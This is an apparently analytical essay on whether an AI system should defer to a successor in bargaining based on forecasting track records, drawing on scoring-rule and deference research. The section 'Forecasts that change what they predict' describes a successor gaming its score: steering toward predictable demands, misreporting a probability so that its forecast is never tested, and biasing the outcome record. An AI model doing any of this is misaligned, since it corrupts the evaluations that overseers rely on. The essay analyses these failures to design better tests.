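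Green's results suggest that simulation can help predict people's decisions. The role-players' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Simulations can also reveal risks that people overlook. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties that ended with the parties cancelling the contract. Unaided judges had put the chance of this at 12%, while role-playing gave an estimate of 42%. In New Zealand, executives of an electricity company acted out how their new competitors would trade. They ignored the results because they differed so much from their own beliefs, and later regretted it.

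But students can play union negotiators because they already know a good deal about how people behave in arguments over money. The predecessor and its successor may both know much less about an advanced AI that can make binding commitments in unfamiliar ways. If the predecessor writes the simulated counterpart, a high score shows that the successor can predict how the predecessor thinks a counterpart would behave. A successor with a more accurate idea of how such an AI behaves could even score lower.

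Using real AI models as the simulated counterparts would be better, but the number of models then limits the evidence. Suppose there are five models, and the differences between the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.1 across episodes with the same model. Then even a million episodes give no more evidence than 5/0.1 = 50 independent forecasts about how the two systems would compare against a new model. A model may also behave differently if it works out that the negotiation isn't real.

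### Small deals

A predecessor that buys computing time or settles minor disputes can quickly collect real outcomes from counterparts with something to lose, which removes the worry that everyone is only pretending. The successor's forecasts would also be about the predecessor's actual counterparts, some of whom might later be on the other side of a major bargain.

However, running more small deals doesn't reduce the difference between small deals and large ones. In the earlier negotiation over 100, demanding 60 was worthwhile if the probability of acceptance was above 0.75. Suppose counterparts accept 80% of similar demands in 5,000 small deals. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so the acceptance rate for small deals is almost certainly above 0.75. The probability of acceptance in a large deal might still be 0.6, and another 5,000 small deals wouldn't show this.

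There are good reasons to expect such differences. A counterpart in a small, repeated deal has an incentive to be reasonable because it wants future business, but a bargain that permanently divides a major resource may leave no future business to protect. Few parties would make an elaborate, verifiable commitment just to win a slightly better price, so the record would contain few commitment races. And a counterpart that knows the predecessor is scoring predictions could behave predictably in a thousand small deals to surprise it in a large one.

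The drug company case gives some weak evidence that skill at one kind of bargain doesn't carry over to another. Green considered an explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who held that people act like the self-interested agents of economic theory in anonymous markets but quite differently in strategic dealings with each other. The company's board never met its customers, and game theorists predicted its decision well. In the five conflicts where the parties dealt with each other directly, game theorists did no better than chance. If small deals are mostly anonymous and large ones mostly aren't, a successor could have an excellent record on small deals and little skill at large ones. Because this is one case chosen after the fact, it shows only that the worry is reasonable.

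The predecessor could look for this problem by comparing the systems on deals of several sizes. If the successor's lead shrinks as the stakes rise, the predecessor shouldn't rely on it in a bargain larger than any in the record. A steady lead across sizes is better evidence than many deals of one size, although applying it to larger deals is still an extrapolation.

### Past negotiations

History offers real high-stakes bargains with known outcomes, but those outcomes are hard to keep from the forecasters. Green disguised most of the conflicts and excluded forecasts from anyone who recognised the conflict. That worked well with people, but a language model that has read about the Euphrates dispute may recognise it from a description of two dry countries in conflict over a dam, even if their names are changed.

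A safer approach is to use only negotiations that ended after both systems' training cutoffs. The successor is usually newer, so its training data may include outcomes missing from the predecessor's, which would make it look like a better forecaster than it is. There may be very few large negotiations that recent.

Search tools can leak answers too, because an article written after a deal may mention the result. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) dealt with this for 130 of its questions by collecting news articles when each question opened. For negotiations, someone would have to collect the articles while the talks were still under way. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoided leaks by asking about events that hadn't happened yet, but a predecessor that did this would again have to wait for outcomes.

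Hindsight can also affect how the questions are written. Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, and somebody who knows how a dispute ended may describe it in a way that hints at the outcome. More fundamentally, the parties in historical negotiations were people and human institutions, and none of them could deploy a subagent with instructions that the other side could audit. The record therefore provides little evidence of how a counterpart would respond to one. It also lacks replies to offers that nobody made, and the predecessor can't fix this by collecting more cases.

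### Scoring against a consensus

Another approach is to get more information from each episode. Part of the noise in a Brier score comes from the outcome itself. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score, 0.88, despite being almost exactly right. In *WOMAC* (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose scoring forecasters against an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome.

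To score one forecaster on one question, their method ranks the other forecasters by accuracy on the remaining questions. It then averages the best few forecasters' answers to the question being scored. The score is the squared distance between that average and the forecaster's own answer. If the average for the unlikely event were 4%, the forecaster who said 6% would score 0.0004. Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked well in practice.

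Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of forecasts about world events, one from 1,683 people answering 50 questions and the other from 304 people answering 58. They scored each person on random samples of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted the person's accuracy on ten other questions. Scores against the consensus predicted accuracy better than scores against outcomes did in both datasets, although the improvement was smaller in the second. Scoring against the consensus could be valuable when few outcomes are available.

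The predecessor and its successor don't have a crowd of forecasters. They could recruit other AI models and human experts, but the theory behind the method assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the true probability is known. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes, and their average would then look precise while being wrong. The theory also assumes that the questions are independent. With eight negotiations, the method would choose the best forecasters for each one by their results on the other seven, so it would still depend on very few outcomes.

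The method could also penalise the successor for the insight that would justify deferring to it. Suppose the counterpart would accept a demand for 60 with probability 0.8, and only the successor has worked this out. The predecessor predicts 0.6, and the best forecasters in the crowd average 0.62. The successor's squared error against the true probability is zero, while the predecessor's is 0.04. But when the consensus stands in for the truth, the successor's error is 0.0324 and the predecessor's is 0.0004, so the predecessor wins and keeps demanding 50.

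## Predictions about offers and threats that are never tried

To choose a demand, a bargainer has to predict the reply to every demand it is considering, but it makes only one of them. In the negotiation over 100, suppose both systems give a demand for 50 a 0.9 chance of being accepted, but the predecessor gives a demand for 60 a 0.6 chance and the successor gives it 0.8. As long as the predecessor is in charge and demands 50, their predictions will score the same, even after a million negotiations, although their disagreement about 60 would lead them to make different demands.

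Threats have a further problem, because a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose our side threatens to cut off trade unless the counterpart pays, and it pays. Both systems may have predicted the payment, but one may have expected ruinous retaliation to an actual cutoff while the other expected the counterpart to barely react. The payment doesn't show which of them was right. If the predecessor considers a commitment and rejects it, there is no evidence of how the counterpart would have responded.

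### Mistakes that experience doesn't correct

The economists Fudenberg and Levine described this kind of situation in 1993 and called it self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the player observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, players are right about that too.

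Suppose the counterpart would accept a demand for 60 with probability 0.8, which would earn the predecessor 48 on average. The predecessor keeps demanding 50 and gets 45 on average, exactly as it predicted. It gives up an average of 3 per negotiation, but nothing it observes gives it a reason to revise its prediction about 60.

The opposite mistake is much easier to notice. If the predecessor believed 0.8 when the truth was 0.6, it would demand 60, and the counterpart would refuse twice as often as expected. So experience tends to correct too much optimism about a move, but not too much pessimism. A predecessor with a long and accurate record should suspect that its remaining mistakes are mostly about moves it thinks are bad. A better-informed successor could help most with those moves, but the record can't show that it is better informed, because a successor with no good reason for its 0.8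 would have the same score.

### Giving every option a chance

The obvious remedy is to demand 60 occasionally. If the true probability is 0.8, the successor's average advantage on each of these demands is 0.2² = 0.04, and by the formula in the previous section, 126 independent demands would detect it with 80% power. If our side demands 60 in one negotiation out of twenty, that takes about 2,520 negotiations. The predecessor expects to lose 9 on each trial (45 − 36), for a total of 1,134, about what it earns from 25 negotiations. That loss is reasonable for small, frequent deals.

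The theory of scoring forecasts that guide decisions leads to the same remedy. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) consider an expert who reports how likely each available action is to succeed. A decision maker uses the report to pick an action, sees what happens, and pays the expert accordingly. A scoring rule is strictly proper in this setting if only an honest report maximises the expert's expected score.

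Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no such rule exists if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, or chooses by any other method without randomness. For example, a predecessor that demands 50 after hearing 0.9 and 0.6 would also demand 50 after hearing 0.9 and 0.1. The counterpart's reply is the same in both cases, so it gives the expert no reason to prefer one report to the other. A score can at best reward honesty about the action the decision maker takes.

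Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper score exists if every action has some chance of being chosen, no matter what the expert reports. Part of their formula divides by the probability of the action, so a mistake about a demand that our side makes one time in twenty counts roughly twenty times as much when we make the demand and see the mistake. They also prove that no strictly proper score exists for a large class of decision rules that sometimes rule out an action, though the proof doesn't cover every such rule. In a separate paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues explicitly state that the decision maker has to give every action a positive probability.

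Randomising can still reward false forecasts when there are several forecasters. Chen and Kash describe a market in which traders take turns to revise the forecasts for two actions, and each earns the improvement in the score. The decision maker chooses each action with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. If the current forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and the next trader believes they are right, the trader does best by changing both to 0.75. The decision maker then can't tell which action is more likely to succeed. The predecessor can avoid this by fixing the probability of each demand before either system makes a forecast. Neither system's forecasts can then influence which demand our side makes, so an ordinary proper score rewards honest forecasts.

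None of this helps much with forecasts about irreversible commitments, which the predecessor most wants to check, because nobody sensible would randomise over such commitments. Suppose our side is considering a permanent, unconditional demand for 60% of a contested resource, and both systems think it would probably start a war. To test their forecasts this way, our side would have to make the commitment whenever the draw required it. If our side would back out instead, the true probability of commitment was zero, and a forecaster that realised this would have no incentive to be careful. Lowering the probability reduces the danger but also the information. At one chance in a thousand, our side would need about 126,000 comparable opportunities to see 126 outcomes, and it may only get one opportunity.

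### Judging from choices alone

The predecessor could instead compare the two systems' recommendations and ignore their forecasts. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies when this can work. In the paper's model, a decision maker and an adviser each choose from the same options in each round. An observer sees both choices, but only the result of the decision maker's choice. The main example is a government and an opposition, but the model also fits a predecessor that bargains while its successor recommends something else.

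If a decision maker and an adviser each choose what they think is best, the record may not show which is better informed. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always yields 2 and a risky option yields either 1 or 3. In a third of the rounds, both choose the safe option. In another third, the decision maker chooses the safe option and the adviser recommends the risky one. In the remaining third, both choose the risky option, and it yields 3 four times out of five.

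Two different situations produce exactly this record. In one, the adviser knows more, and the risky option would have yielded an average of 2.6 in the disputed rounds, so taking the adviser's recommendation would have gained 0.6 per disputed round. In the other, the decision maker knows more, and the risky option would have yielded an average of 1.8, so taking the recommendation would have lost 0.2 per disputed round. An observer could not tell the two situations apart, however much data of this kind they had.

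The observer can do better if the two parties care only about winning the test. In Babichenko's model, one party knows everything the other knows, plus something that would lead to better decisions, and the observer doesn't know what information either has. The main results concern scoring tests, which score each round by a fixed formula and pick the winner from the average. If both parties choose at the same time, some scoring test will identify the better-informed one in the long run.

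In the two-option test, the decision maker gains points equal to the result if its choice matches the adviser's, and loses that many if it doesn't. The decision maker wins ties. This is a guessing game with higher stakes on the more valuable option. The decision maker can protect itself only by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected value, which requires knowing the values. An adviser who knows them better can tell when the decision maker has the proportions wrong, and take advantage.

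This makes the decision maker avoid good options. If both parties know that one option yields 9 and the other yields 1, the decision maker takes the better one only 10% of the time. Other scoring tests can't fully avoid this problem. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of what good decisions would have achieved. Flipping a coin already achieves half. The test can also be very slow. If a better-informed adviser's edge is worth 0.1 points per round, the paper's guarantee for a finite test applies only from 160,000 rounds, although a test might well succeed sooner.

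Timing also matters, because one system may see the other's choice before making its own, as when a successor comments on a demand that the predecessor has already chosen. Babichenko proves that no scoring test works for such sequential choices in general. A test is possible if one option has a known result, such as accepting a standing offer of 45, and the adviser goes first. The observer then scores only the rounds in which the decision maker takes the risk, and charges the adviser for the money its advice would have lost. But a better-informed decision maker wins this test by taking the risk only when it can tell that the adviser's recommendation is wrong. When the adviser recommends a risk, the decision maker takes it if it is bad and declines it if it is good. If the decision maker goes first, no test works even in this special case, so an adviser that knows accepting 45 was a mistake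 cannot prove it.

Some of these limits come from treating every round alike. With simultaneous choices, the observer could run the guessing game only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and mostly reward good results in the others. That uses only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds and has almost no effect on long-run results. It still requires a very long series of choices, and the assumption about information may not hold for two AI systems. A successor might understand AI counterparts better in general while the predecessor knows more about this particular one, in which case neither would be better informed in Babichenko's sense.

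Babichenko also suggests two changes that would make the problem much easier. One is to have both parties forecast the result of whatever the decision maker chooses, then select the party whose forecasts have the lower average squared error. This supports scoring predictions rather than recommendations, but it wouldn't help in the example that opened this section. Both systems give the demand for 50 a 0.9 chance, so the successor's better information about 60 never affects a forecast that anyone can score. The suggestion works only if the extra information also improves forecasts about the options our side takes.

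The other change is to let both the predecessor and the successor make decisions. The predecessor could handle some small deals, leave others to the successor, and compare what they earn. This can reveal the difference, but it takes many negotiations. If the predecessor earns 45 on average by demanding 50 and the successor earns 48 by demanding 60, each would need about 700 independent negotiations for the usual 80% chance of detecting the gap. Scoring forecasts on the demands for 60 would take 126 negotiations. So if our side is willing to try the disputed demand, it learns a lot more from each trial by asking for predictions first.

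### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system that both bargains and forecasts can improve its forecasting score by making the negotiation more predictable. In the extreme case, it could demand all 100 and forecast a certain refusal, which would earn a perfect Brier score but no money. A less obvious and more worrying case is a choice between two reasonable demands. If the successor correctly forecasts a 90% chance that a demand of 50 is accepted and an 80% chance for a demand of 60, its expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first and 0.16 for the second, because the first outcome is easier to predict. A successor that optimizes only its score would therefore favor demanding 50, even though its own forecasts imply that demanding 60 is worth more to our side.

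The successor could keep a false forecast from being tested even without controlling the bargaining. If the predecessor acts on its forecasts, the successor could falsely report a 0.7 chance that a demand of 60 would be accepted. That is below the 0.75 threshold, so the predecessor would demand 50 instead and the forecast about 60 would never be tested.

People in experiments face similar temptations. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) describe a student who answers a multiple-choice question and then earns money for predicting whether the answer was right. A student who is unsure of the right answer but certain that one option is wrong may do best by choosing the wrong option and confidently predicting failure. They also cite Nyarko and Schotter's worry that players in a game might settle on predictable moves to earn more from their forecasts. Rutström and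 Wilcox found that paying people for forecasts changed how they played a repeated game, although Pęski and Stewart think this may have come more from how people thought about the game than from distorted incentives. If forecasting also changes how AI systems bargain, a predecessor that asks for forecasts during a negotiation may not see how the successor would bargain without them.

A forecast can also affect the outcome if the counterpart learns of it. A counterpart that learns the successor gives the talks a 90% chance of failing may stop making concessions and prepare for a breakdown. The forecast then looks accurate partly because it helped cause the failure. Keeping forecasts private until the episode ends prevents the counterpart from learning them directly, but our side might still reveal the forecast by preparing for a breakdown.

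Finally, a forecaster may influence the record of what happened. Whether a counterpart has walked away or breached a deal is partly a matter of interpretation, and a successor that summarises the negotiation could interpret it in favour of its own forecast. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that advice should be free to shape a decision but shouldn't shape the outcome used to grade the advice. The paper gives a bound on how much influence is tolerable. Under the Brier score, a successor that believes an outcome has a probability of 0.8 expects its score to be worse by 0.04 if it reports 0.6. If the successor has no other interest in the decision, the bound guarantees that it still expects a better score from reporting 0.8, as long as its report can shift the probability of the recorded outcome by less than two percentage points. That limit is strict, so it would be safer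 for the predecessor to settle outcomes from the original messages, without seeing the successor's forecasts.

### Remedies and their limits

Scoring a forecaster against a rival can stop it from steering our side towards predictable options. Della Penna credits a 2024 paper by Hudson with showing that zero-sum scoring, in which one forecaster's gain is the other's loss, can remove the incentive to steer under certain conditions. Suppose our side scores the successor by the predecessor's squared error minus the successor's own. If both systems hold the same beliefs and the predecessor reports honestly, an honest successor expects a score of zero whichever demand our side makes, because unpredictability raises both systems' expected errors equally. A dishonest forecast for the demand our side makes can only lower the successor's expected score.

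But the predecessor is running the test because the two systems may hold different beliefs, and when they do, the successor has a new reason to steer which demand our side makes. Suppose the successor thinks the counterpart would accept 60 with probability 0.7, while the predecessor predicts 0.6. If the successor reports 0.7, our side demands 50, and the successor gains nothing because the two systems agree about that demand. If it reports 0.76, our side demands 60, and the successor expects to beat the predecessor by 0.1² − 0.06² = 0.0064. By the successor's own estimate, our side then loses 3 on average, because demanding 60 is worth 42 and demanding 50 is worth 45.

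Othman and Sandholm found the same problem in markets for forecasts about decisions. In their example, which Chen and Kash repeat, a trader believes that two actions would succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, but the market's estimates are 0.8 and 0.3. Correcting the second estimate to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the decision maker still takes the first action. Raising it to 0.81 gets the decision maker to take the second action, and the trader is paid for the correction. Comparing the two systems only in negotiations where the successor's forecasts can't affect the demand avoids this problem, but it requires trying some demands that look bad.

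Another approach is to change the question. Pęski and Stewart ask which questions a researcher can reward people for answering honestly without giving them a reason to change what they choose. Questions about the expected payoff of the chosen action always qualify, and so do questions whose answers don't depend on the action. The question "Was your choice the best one?" often doesn't qualify, because a reward for a confident answer may lead people to choose an action with a clear result over one with a high average payoff.

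For bargaining, the predecessor could ask the successor how much it expects our side to get, as a fraction of 60. The predecessor then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the successor's answer is at least as high as the number, the successor wins a prize with a probability equal to the fraction our side actually gets. Otherwise, it wins with a probability equal to the random number. The successor does best by answering honestly, because overstating its expectation would sometimes make it turn down better odds, and understating it would sometimes make it accept worse ones. If it expects a fraction q and says so, its chance of winning is (1 + q²)/2, which is 0.82 if it demands 60 (q = 0.8) and about 0.78 if it demands 50 (q = 0.75). Because this chance rises with q, the prize rewards both honest forecasting and good bargaining. The answer also reveals the probability of acceptance, because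 a successor that demands 60 and expects 48 must think there is a 0.8 chance that the counterpart accepts.

In a related design, the expert recommends one action and forecasts only that action's outcome. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, investigates which scores make an expert honest about both, and Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can learn its preferred action this way for a broad class of preferences. These designs would work for irreversible commitments in the sense that nobody has to randomise, but they reward accuracy only about the action our side takes. If the successor recommends 50, its opinion about 60 is still not scored.

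Questions about regret, meaning how much more our side would have got from the best available demand, also depend on replies to demands that were never made. After a demand for 50, our side can't work out its regret without knowing whether the counterpart would have accepted 60. Pęski and Stewart show that researchers can always reward honest answers about regret without distorting the choice, but they assume that the researcher eventually learns the state of the world, which in a negotiation includes how the counterpart would have replied to every demand. They also assume that the chosen action doesn't affect the state, which fails if a high demand makes the counterpart more stubborn.

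In a laboratory, researchers can get these missing replies by having each participant commit in advance to which offers it would accept. They can then score predictions about every possible offer, including those nobody makes. A real counterpart has little reason to reveal what it would accept. If it expects to bargain with us again and we ask after the deal whether it would have accepted 60, it will probably say no even if that is false.

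## When more accurate predictions lead to better offers

Philosophical work on deference provides the best theoretical support for testing a successor on its predictions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) compares deferring to an expert with giving it power of attorney. You defer to an expert if you would rather use its probabilities than your own for every decision you might face. The expert could be a person, a body of evidence or, here, a successor.

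They prove that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, where "reasonable" means proper. The preference implies the expectation because choosing an estimate is itself a decision, with accuracy as the payoff. If you would use the expert's probabilities for every decision, you would use them for that one. The converse is more surprising, and it's the direction the predecessor needs. If it expects the successor to be more accurate on every such measure, it should prefer to choose its demands using the successor's probabilities.

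### Experts that doubt themselves

Both conditions are equivalent to a principle called Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the amount our side would get by demanding 60. Then for every X and every number t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

So if you learned only that the successor expects at least 48 from demanding 60, you would expect at least 48 too. The same is true with "at most" in place of "at least".

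Reflection, an older principle, is stricter. It requires you to adopt the expert's exact opinions once you learn them, which is impossible if the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones worth following. Suppose you think a counterpart is equally likely to be bluffing or firm, and you know the expert will give bluffing a probability of 0.9 if the counterpart is bluffing and 0.2 if it is firm. When you hear 0.9, you can infer that the counterpart is certainly bluffing, so you shouldn't adopt 0.9 yourself. The expert can't infer this, because it leaves a 0.1 chance that 0.2 is the opinion worth following. Total Trust still works in this case. Your new probability is 1, which is at least 0.9, and you would let the expert's opinion decide your bets because it is always closer to the truth than your original 50-50.

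A popular way to repair Reflection is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak, because it permits deference to someone who always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the wrong answer. Total Trust rules that out, but a successor can still deserve deference under it while admitting that it may be misreading a counterpart.

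### Deferring on one subject

A successor that predicts counterparts well may know little about anything else. Dorst and colleagues describe a local version of Total Trust that suits this case, because it covers only quantities that depend on the answer to one question. For a predecessor, the question might be how a particular counterpart would reply to each possible demand. The link between trust and accuracy still holds, since they prove it for each quantity separately. For decisions, they prove that if you prefer the expert's probabilities for every decision on a subject, you trust it on that subject. The predecessor needs the converse, that if you trust the expert on a subject, you prefer its probabilities for every decision on it. That is a conjecture, although it holds in some simple cases.

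In one of these cases, the expert gives an event a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, 0.6 half the time, and 0 the remaining quarter. The expert is always right when certain, but you think the event happens only half the time when the expert says 0.6. Before hearing the forecast, you give the event a probability of 0.5. You satisfy local Total Trust, and you would rather use the expert's number than your constant 0.5. But when you hear 0.6, you would do better to use 0.5. So even if the successor is the better forecaster, a predecessor that hears its forecasts before choosing a demand may be able to improve on them.

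### From the theorem to a track record

The theorem is about the accuracy that the predecessor expects, given its own beliefs, while a track record shows past accuracy. To base its expectations on the track record, the predecessor has to judge that the successor's lead wasn't luck and that future counterparts will resemble past ones. If its beliefs about counterparts are inaccurate enough, it may expect the worse predictor to be the better one, and following the theorem would then lead it to defer to that system.

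But the predecessor doesn't have to wait for statistical proof. In *Distinguishing between skill and value in hurricane forecasting*, Jarman and Smith (2012) argue that people confuse skill with value when they claim that improved hurricane forecasts have little value because it would take decades to establish that they are better. A predecessor with other good reasons to expect better forecasts from its successor could likewise benefit from them long before the scores show that they are better.

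The theorem also combines the expert's probabilities with the aims of whoever consults the expert. The successor says how likely the counterpart is to accept 60, and the predecessor decides how good or bad each outcome would be. The predecessor delegates much less this way than if it let a system with its own aims do the bargaining. When the predecessor can list the possible demands, it can ask for the successor's probabilities and do the arithmetic itself, which gives it the theorem's benefit without handing over the choice. This won't always work, since one reason to want a wiser successor is that it might think of options the predecessor would miss.

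Finally, the theorem requires the predecessor to expect better accuracy on every reasonable measure, while a test normally uses only one. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which you expect the expert to have a better Brier score than you on every yes-or-no question, but you still shouldn't trust the expert. On one question, the expert says 0.9 half the time, and the event happens in 80% of those cases. The other half of the time the expert says 0.4, and the event never happens. You always say 0.4. Your expected Brier score is 0.24 and the expert's is 0.165, which is much better. But suppose someone offers you a bet that is worth taking only if the event's probability is above 0.85. You would decline it based on your own forecast, but if you relied on the expert's forecast of 0.9, you would take it and lose money on average.

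### A closer forecast and a worse demand

The same thing can happen in the negotiation over 100. Demanding 50 is worth 45 on average, so demanding 60 is better only if the counterpart would accept it with probability above 0.75. If the true probability is 0.70, demanding 60 is worth 42 on average, and our side should demand 50.

The predecessor forecasts 0.60 and the successor forecasts 0.76. The successor's forecast is closer to the truth, and over many such cases it gets a better average Brier score (0.2136 against 0.22) and a better logarithmic score (0.620 against 0.632). But 0.76 is above the threshold, so our side will demand 60 and lose 3 on average if it relies on the successor. The predecessor's forecast leads to the right demand even though it is less accurate. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because it would only make us more certain that the successor forecasts better.

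The explanation is that a proper score averages a forecaster's performance over many different decisions. Researchers have known this about yes-or-no forecasts since the 1960s, and Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended the result to other kinds of forecast. For each threshold θ between 0 and 1, there is a simple score that charges the forecaster

- θ if the forecast is above θ and the event doesn't happen,
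- 1 − θ if the forecast is θ or lower and the event happens,
- nothing otherwise.

These charges match our side's possible losses. With a threshold of 0.75 and a demand for 60, the first charge is 0.75 × 60 = 45, which our side loses by demanding 60 from a counterpart who refuses. The second is 0.25 × 60 = 15, which it misses by demanding 45 from a counterpart who would have accepted 60.

Every proper score is a weighted average of these simple scores. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) includes a short derivation. If the forecast is x and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster pays 2θ at every threshold below x, and

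∫₀ˣ 2θ dθ = x².

If the event happens, the forecaster's penalty is 2(1 − θ) at every threshold θ above x, which adds up to (1 − x)². The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)) instead, so thresholds near 0 and 1 count for more.

The predecessor's forecast of 0.60 and the successor's forecast of 0.76 lead to different choices only at thresholds between them. If the true probability is 0.70, the expected advantage of the successor's forecast at a threshold θ in this range is 0.70 − θ. Its forecast leads to the better choice at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.70, and to the worse choice from 0.70 to 0.76. Our side should therefore prefer the successor's forecast if the safer demand is worth between 36 and 42, and the predecessor's if it is worth between 42 and 45.6. The Brier score weights each threshold by 2, so the successor gains 0.01 over the first range and loses 0.0036 over the second.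 The difference, 0.0064, is its lead in the Brier score. But our side faces only the threshold of 0.75, where the successor's advantage is −0.05. Multiplying by 60 gives the loss of 3.

A more accurate forecast can't lead to a worse choice when both forecasts err in the same direction. If the predecessor forecasts 0.60 and the successor 0.66, the successor's advice is at least as good at every threshold. When a more accurate forecast does lead to a worse choice, the loss is limited. A forecast that is off by 0.06 leads to the wrong demand only if the threshold is within 0.06 of the true probability, so our side loses at most 0.06 × 60 = 3.6 on average. The predecessor's forecast is off by 0.10, so our side could lose up to 6 if the safer demand were worth less. The successor is therefore the safer choice if our side doesn't know what the threshold will be.

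### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

The predecessor could avoid choosing a particular score by comparing the two systems at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average penalty against the threshold in what they call a Murphy diagram. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a forecaster with a lower penalty at every threshold also does better on every proper score. For yes-or-no questions, this is the track-record version of the theorem's condition that accuracy be better on every measure.

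A successor should pass this test if it knows everything that the forecaster it is compared with knows, and both make perfect use of their information. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that, under these conditions, the better-informed forecaster is at least as good on every proper score. Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. Ehm and colleagues also examined artificial data on ten forecasters and 21 events, designed to resemble a public forecasting survey. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 possible pairs. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) acknowledges that such inconclusive results may be unwelcome to people who have to make a decision, and the predecessor has to decide who will do the bargaining.

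### Scoring only the thresholds that matter

A more practical approach is to ignore thresholds our side will never face. In medical research, Assel and colleagues (2017) criticised the Brier score for giving weight to thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores, Schiff and colleagues respond in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) with a Brier score restricted to a band of plausible thresholds. To compare two forecasters, the scorer moves any forecast outside the band to the nearest edge, then calculates Brier scores as usual.

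Suppose the predecessor expects the safer demand to be worth between 43.2 and 46.8, which puts the threshold for demanding 60 between 0.72 and 0.78. The successor's prediction of 0.76 is within that range, so it is unchanged, while the predecessor's 0.60 is raised to 0.72, the bottom of the range. If the true probability is 0.70, the successor's and predecessor's squared errors are 0.0036 and 0.0004 respectively, so the predecessor now scores better, as it should.

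Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but guidelines disagree about whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four models that predict this risk, one of which they had adjusted to focus on a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the adjusted model had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415, while the others scored 0.0263. Over thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, about 18% lower than the rest.

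The result depends on the band of thresholds, and in the negotiation the successor would win again if the band extended from below 0.64 to 0.76 or higher. A narrow band also gives a forecaster less reason to be careful. The restricted score is still proper, but if the band starts at 0.72, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 get the same score. These scores would not help a predecessor that later faced a threshold of 0.4 decide which system to believe.

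Comparing the systems by accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is much worse than using a slightly wrong band. Accuracy is equivalent to scoring at a threshold of 0.5, so both systems get the same score here, because 0.60 and 0.76 both count as predictions that the counterpart will accept. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

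The threshold may depend on another forecast. The figure of 0.75 assumes that the counterpart would accept a demand of 50 with probability 0.9. If the successor thinks the probability is 0.95, it will value that safer demand at 47.5 and demand 60 only if it thinks the counterpart would accept 60 with a probability above about 0.79. The predecessor should therefore work out which demand follows from each system's combined forecasts, although it can see the counterpart's reply only to the demand our side makes.

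More accurate predictions may not lead to better offers when the counterpart has more than two possible replies, such as accepting, making a counteroffer or walking away. Dorst and colleagues construct a gamble with three outcomes, which gains 29, loses 3 or loses 13. The expert will recommend it whatever its opinions turn out to be, expecting to gain between 0.3 and 6.9. You expect to lose 0.26 by taking the gamble, yet you expect the expert to do better than you on every standard proper score for yes-or-no questions about the outcome. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* illustrates a related problem with a fruit grower who can take three different actions against frost. When there are more than two possible states of the weather, a more accurate forecast isn't always more valuable. Dorst and colleagues restore the equivalence between accuracy and value by also scoring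 estimates of quantities. A predecessor could do this by asking each system how much it expects our side to get from a demand, and scoring the answers.

### The extra data

Focusing the comparison on the relevant thresholds usually takes more data because, as Ehm and colleagues point out, an item affects the comparison at a given threshold only if that threshold lies between the two forecasts.

Suppose the counterpart would accept 60 with probability 0.8, and the successor forecasts 0.8 while the predecessor forecasts 0.6. The table shows how many independent demands for 60 our side would have to make to have an 80% chance of detecting the successor's advantage.

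| Thresholds that count | Demands for 60 |
|---|---|
| All, as in the ordinary Brier score | 126 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 224 |
| 0.75 only | 502 |

These figures assume that the systems disagree this much every time. If their forecasts fall on opposite sides of 0.75 in only one negotiation out of five, the single-threshold comparison needs about 2,500 demands. Real forecasting records can also be too short to settle a comparison. Ehm and colleagues compared professional forecasts of American recessions with those of a statistical model over 186 quarters. The professionals did better at every threshold, but their lead was statistically significant only at low thresholds.

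The predecessor could also keep the more accurate forecaster and correct for its exaggeration, treating a forecast of 0.76 as 0.70 and demanding 50. This combines the successor's better understanding with the right choice, but reliably distinguishing a 70% acceptance rate from a 75% one takes about 659 independent replies to offers with forecasts near 0.76.

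## Whether better predictors bargain better in experiments

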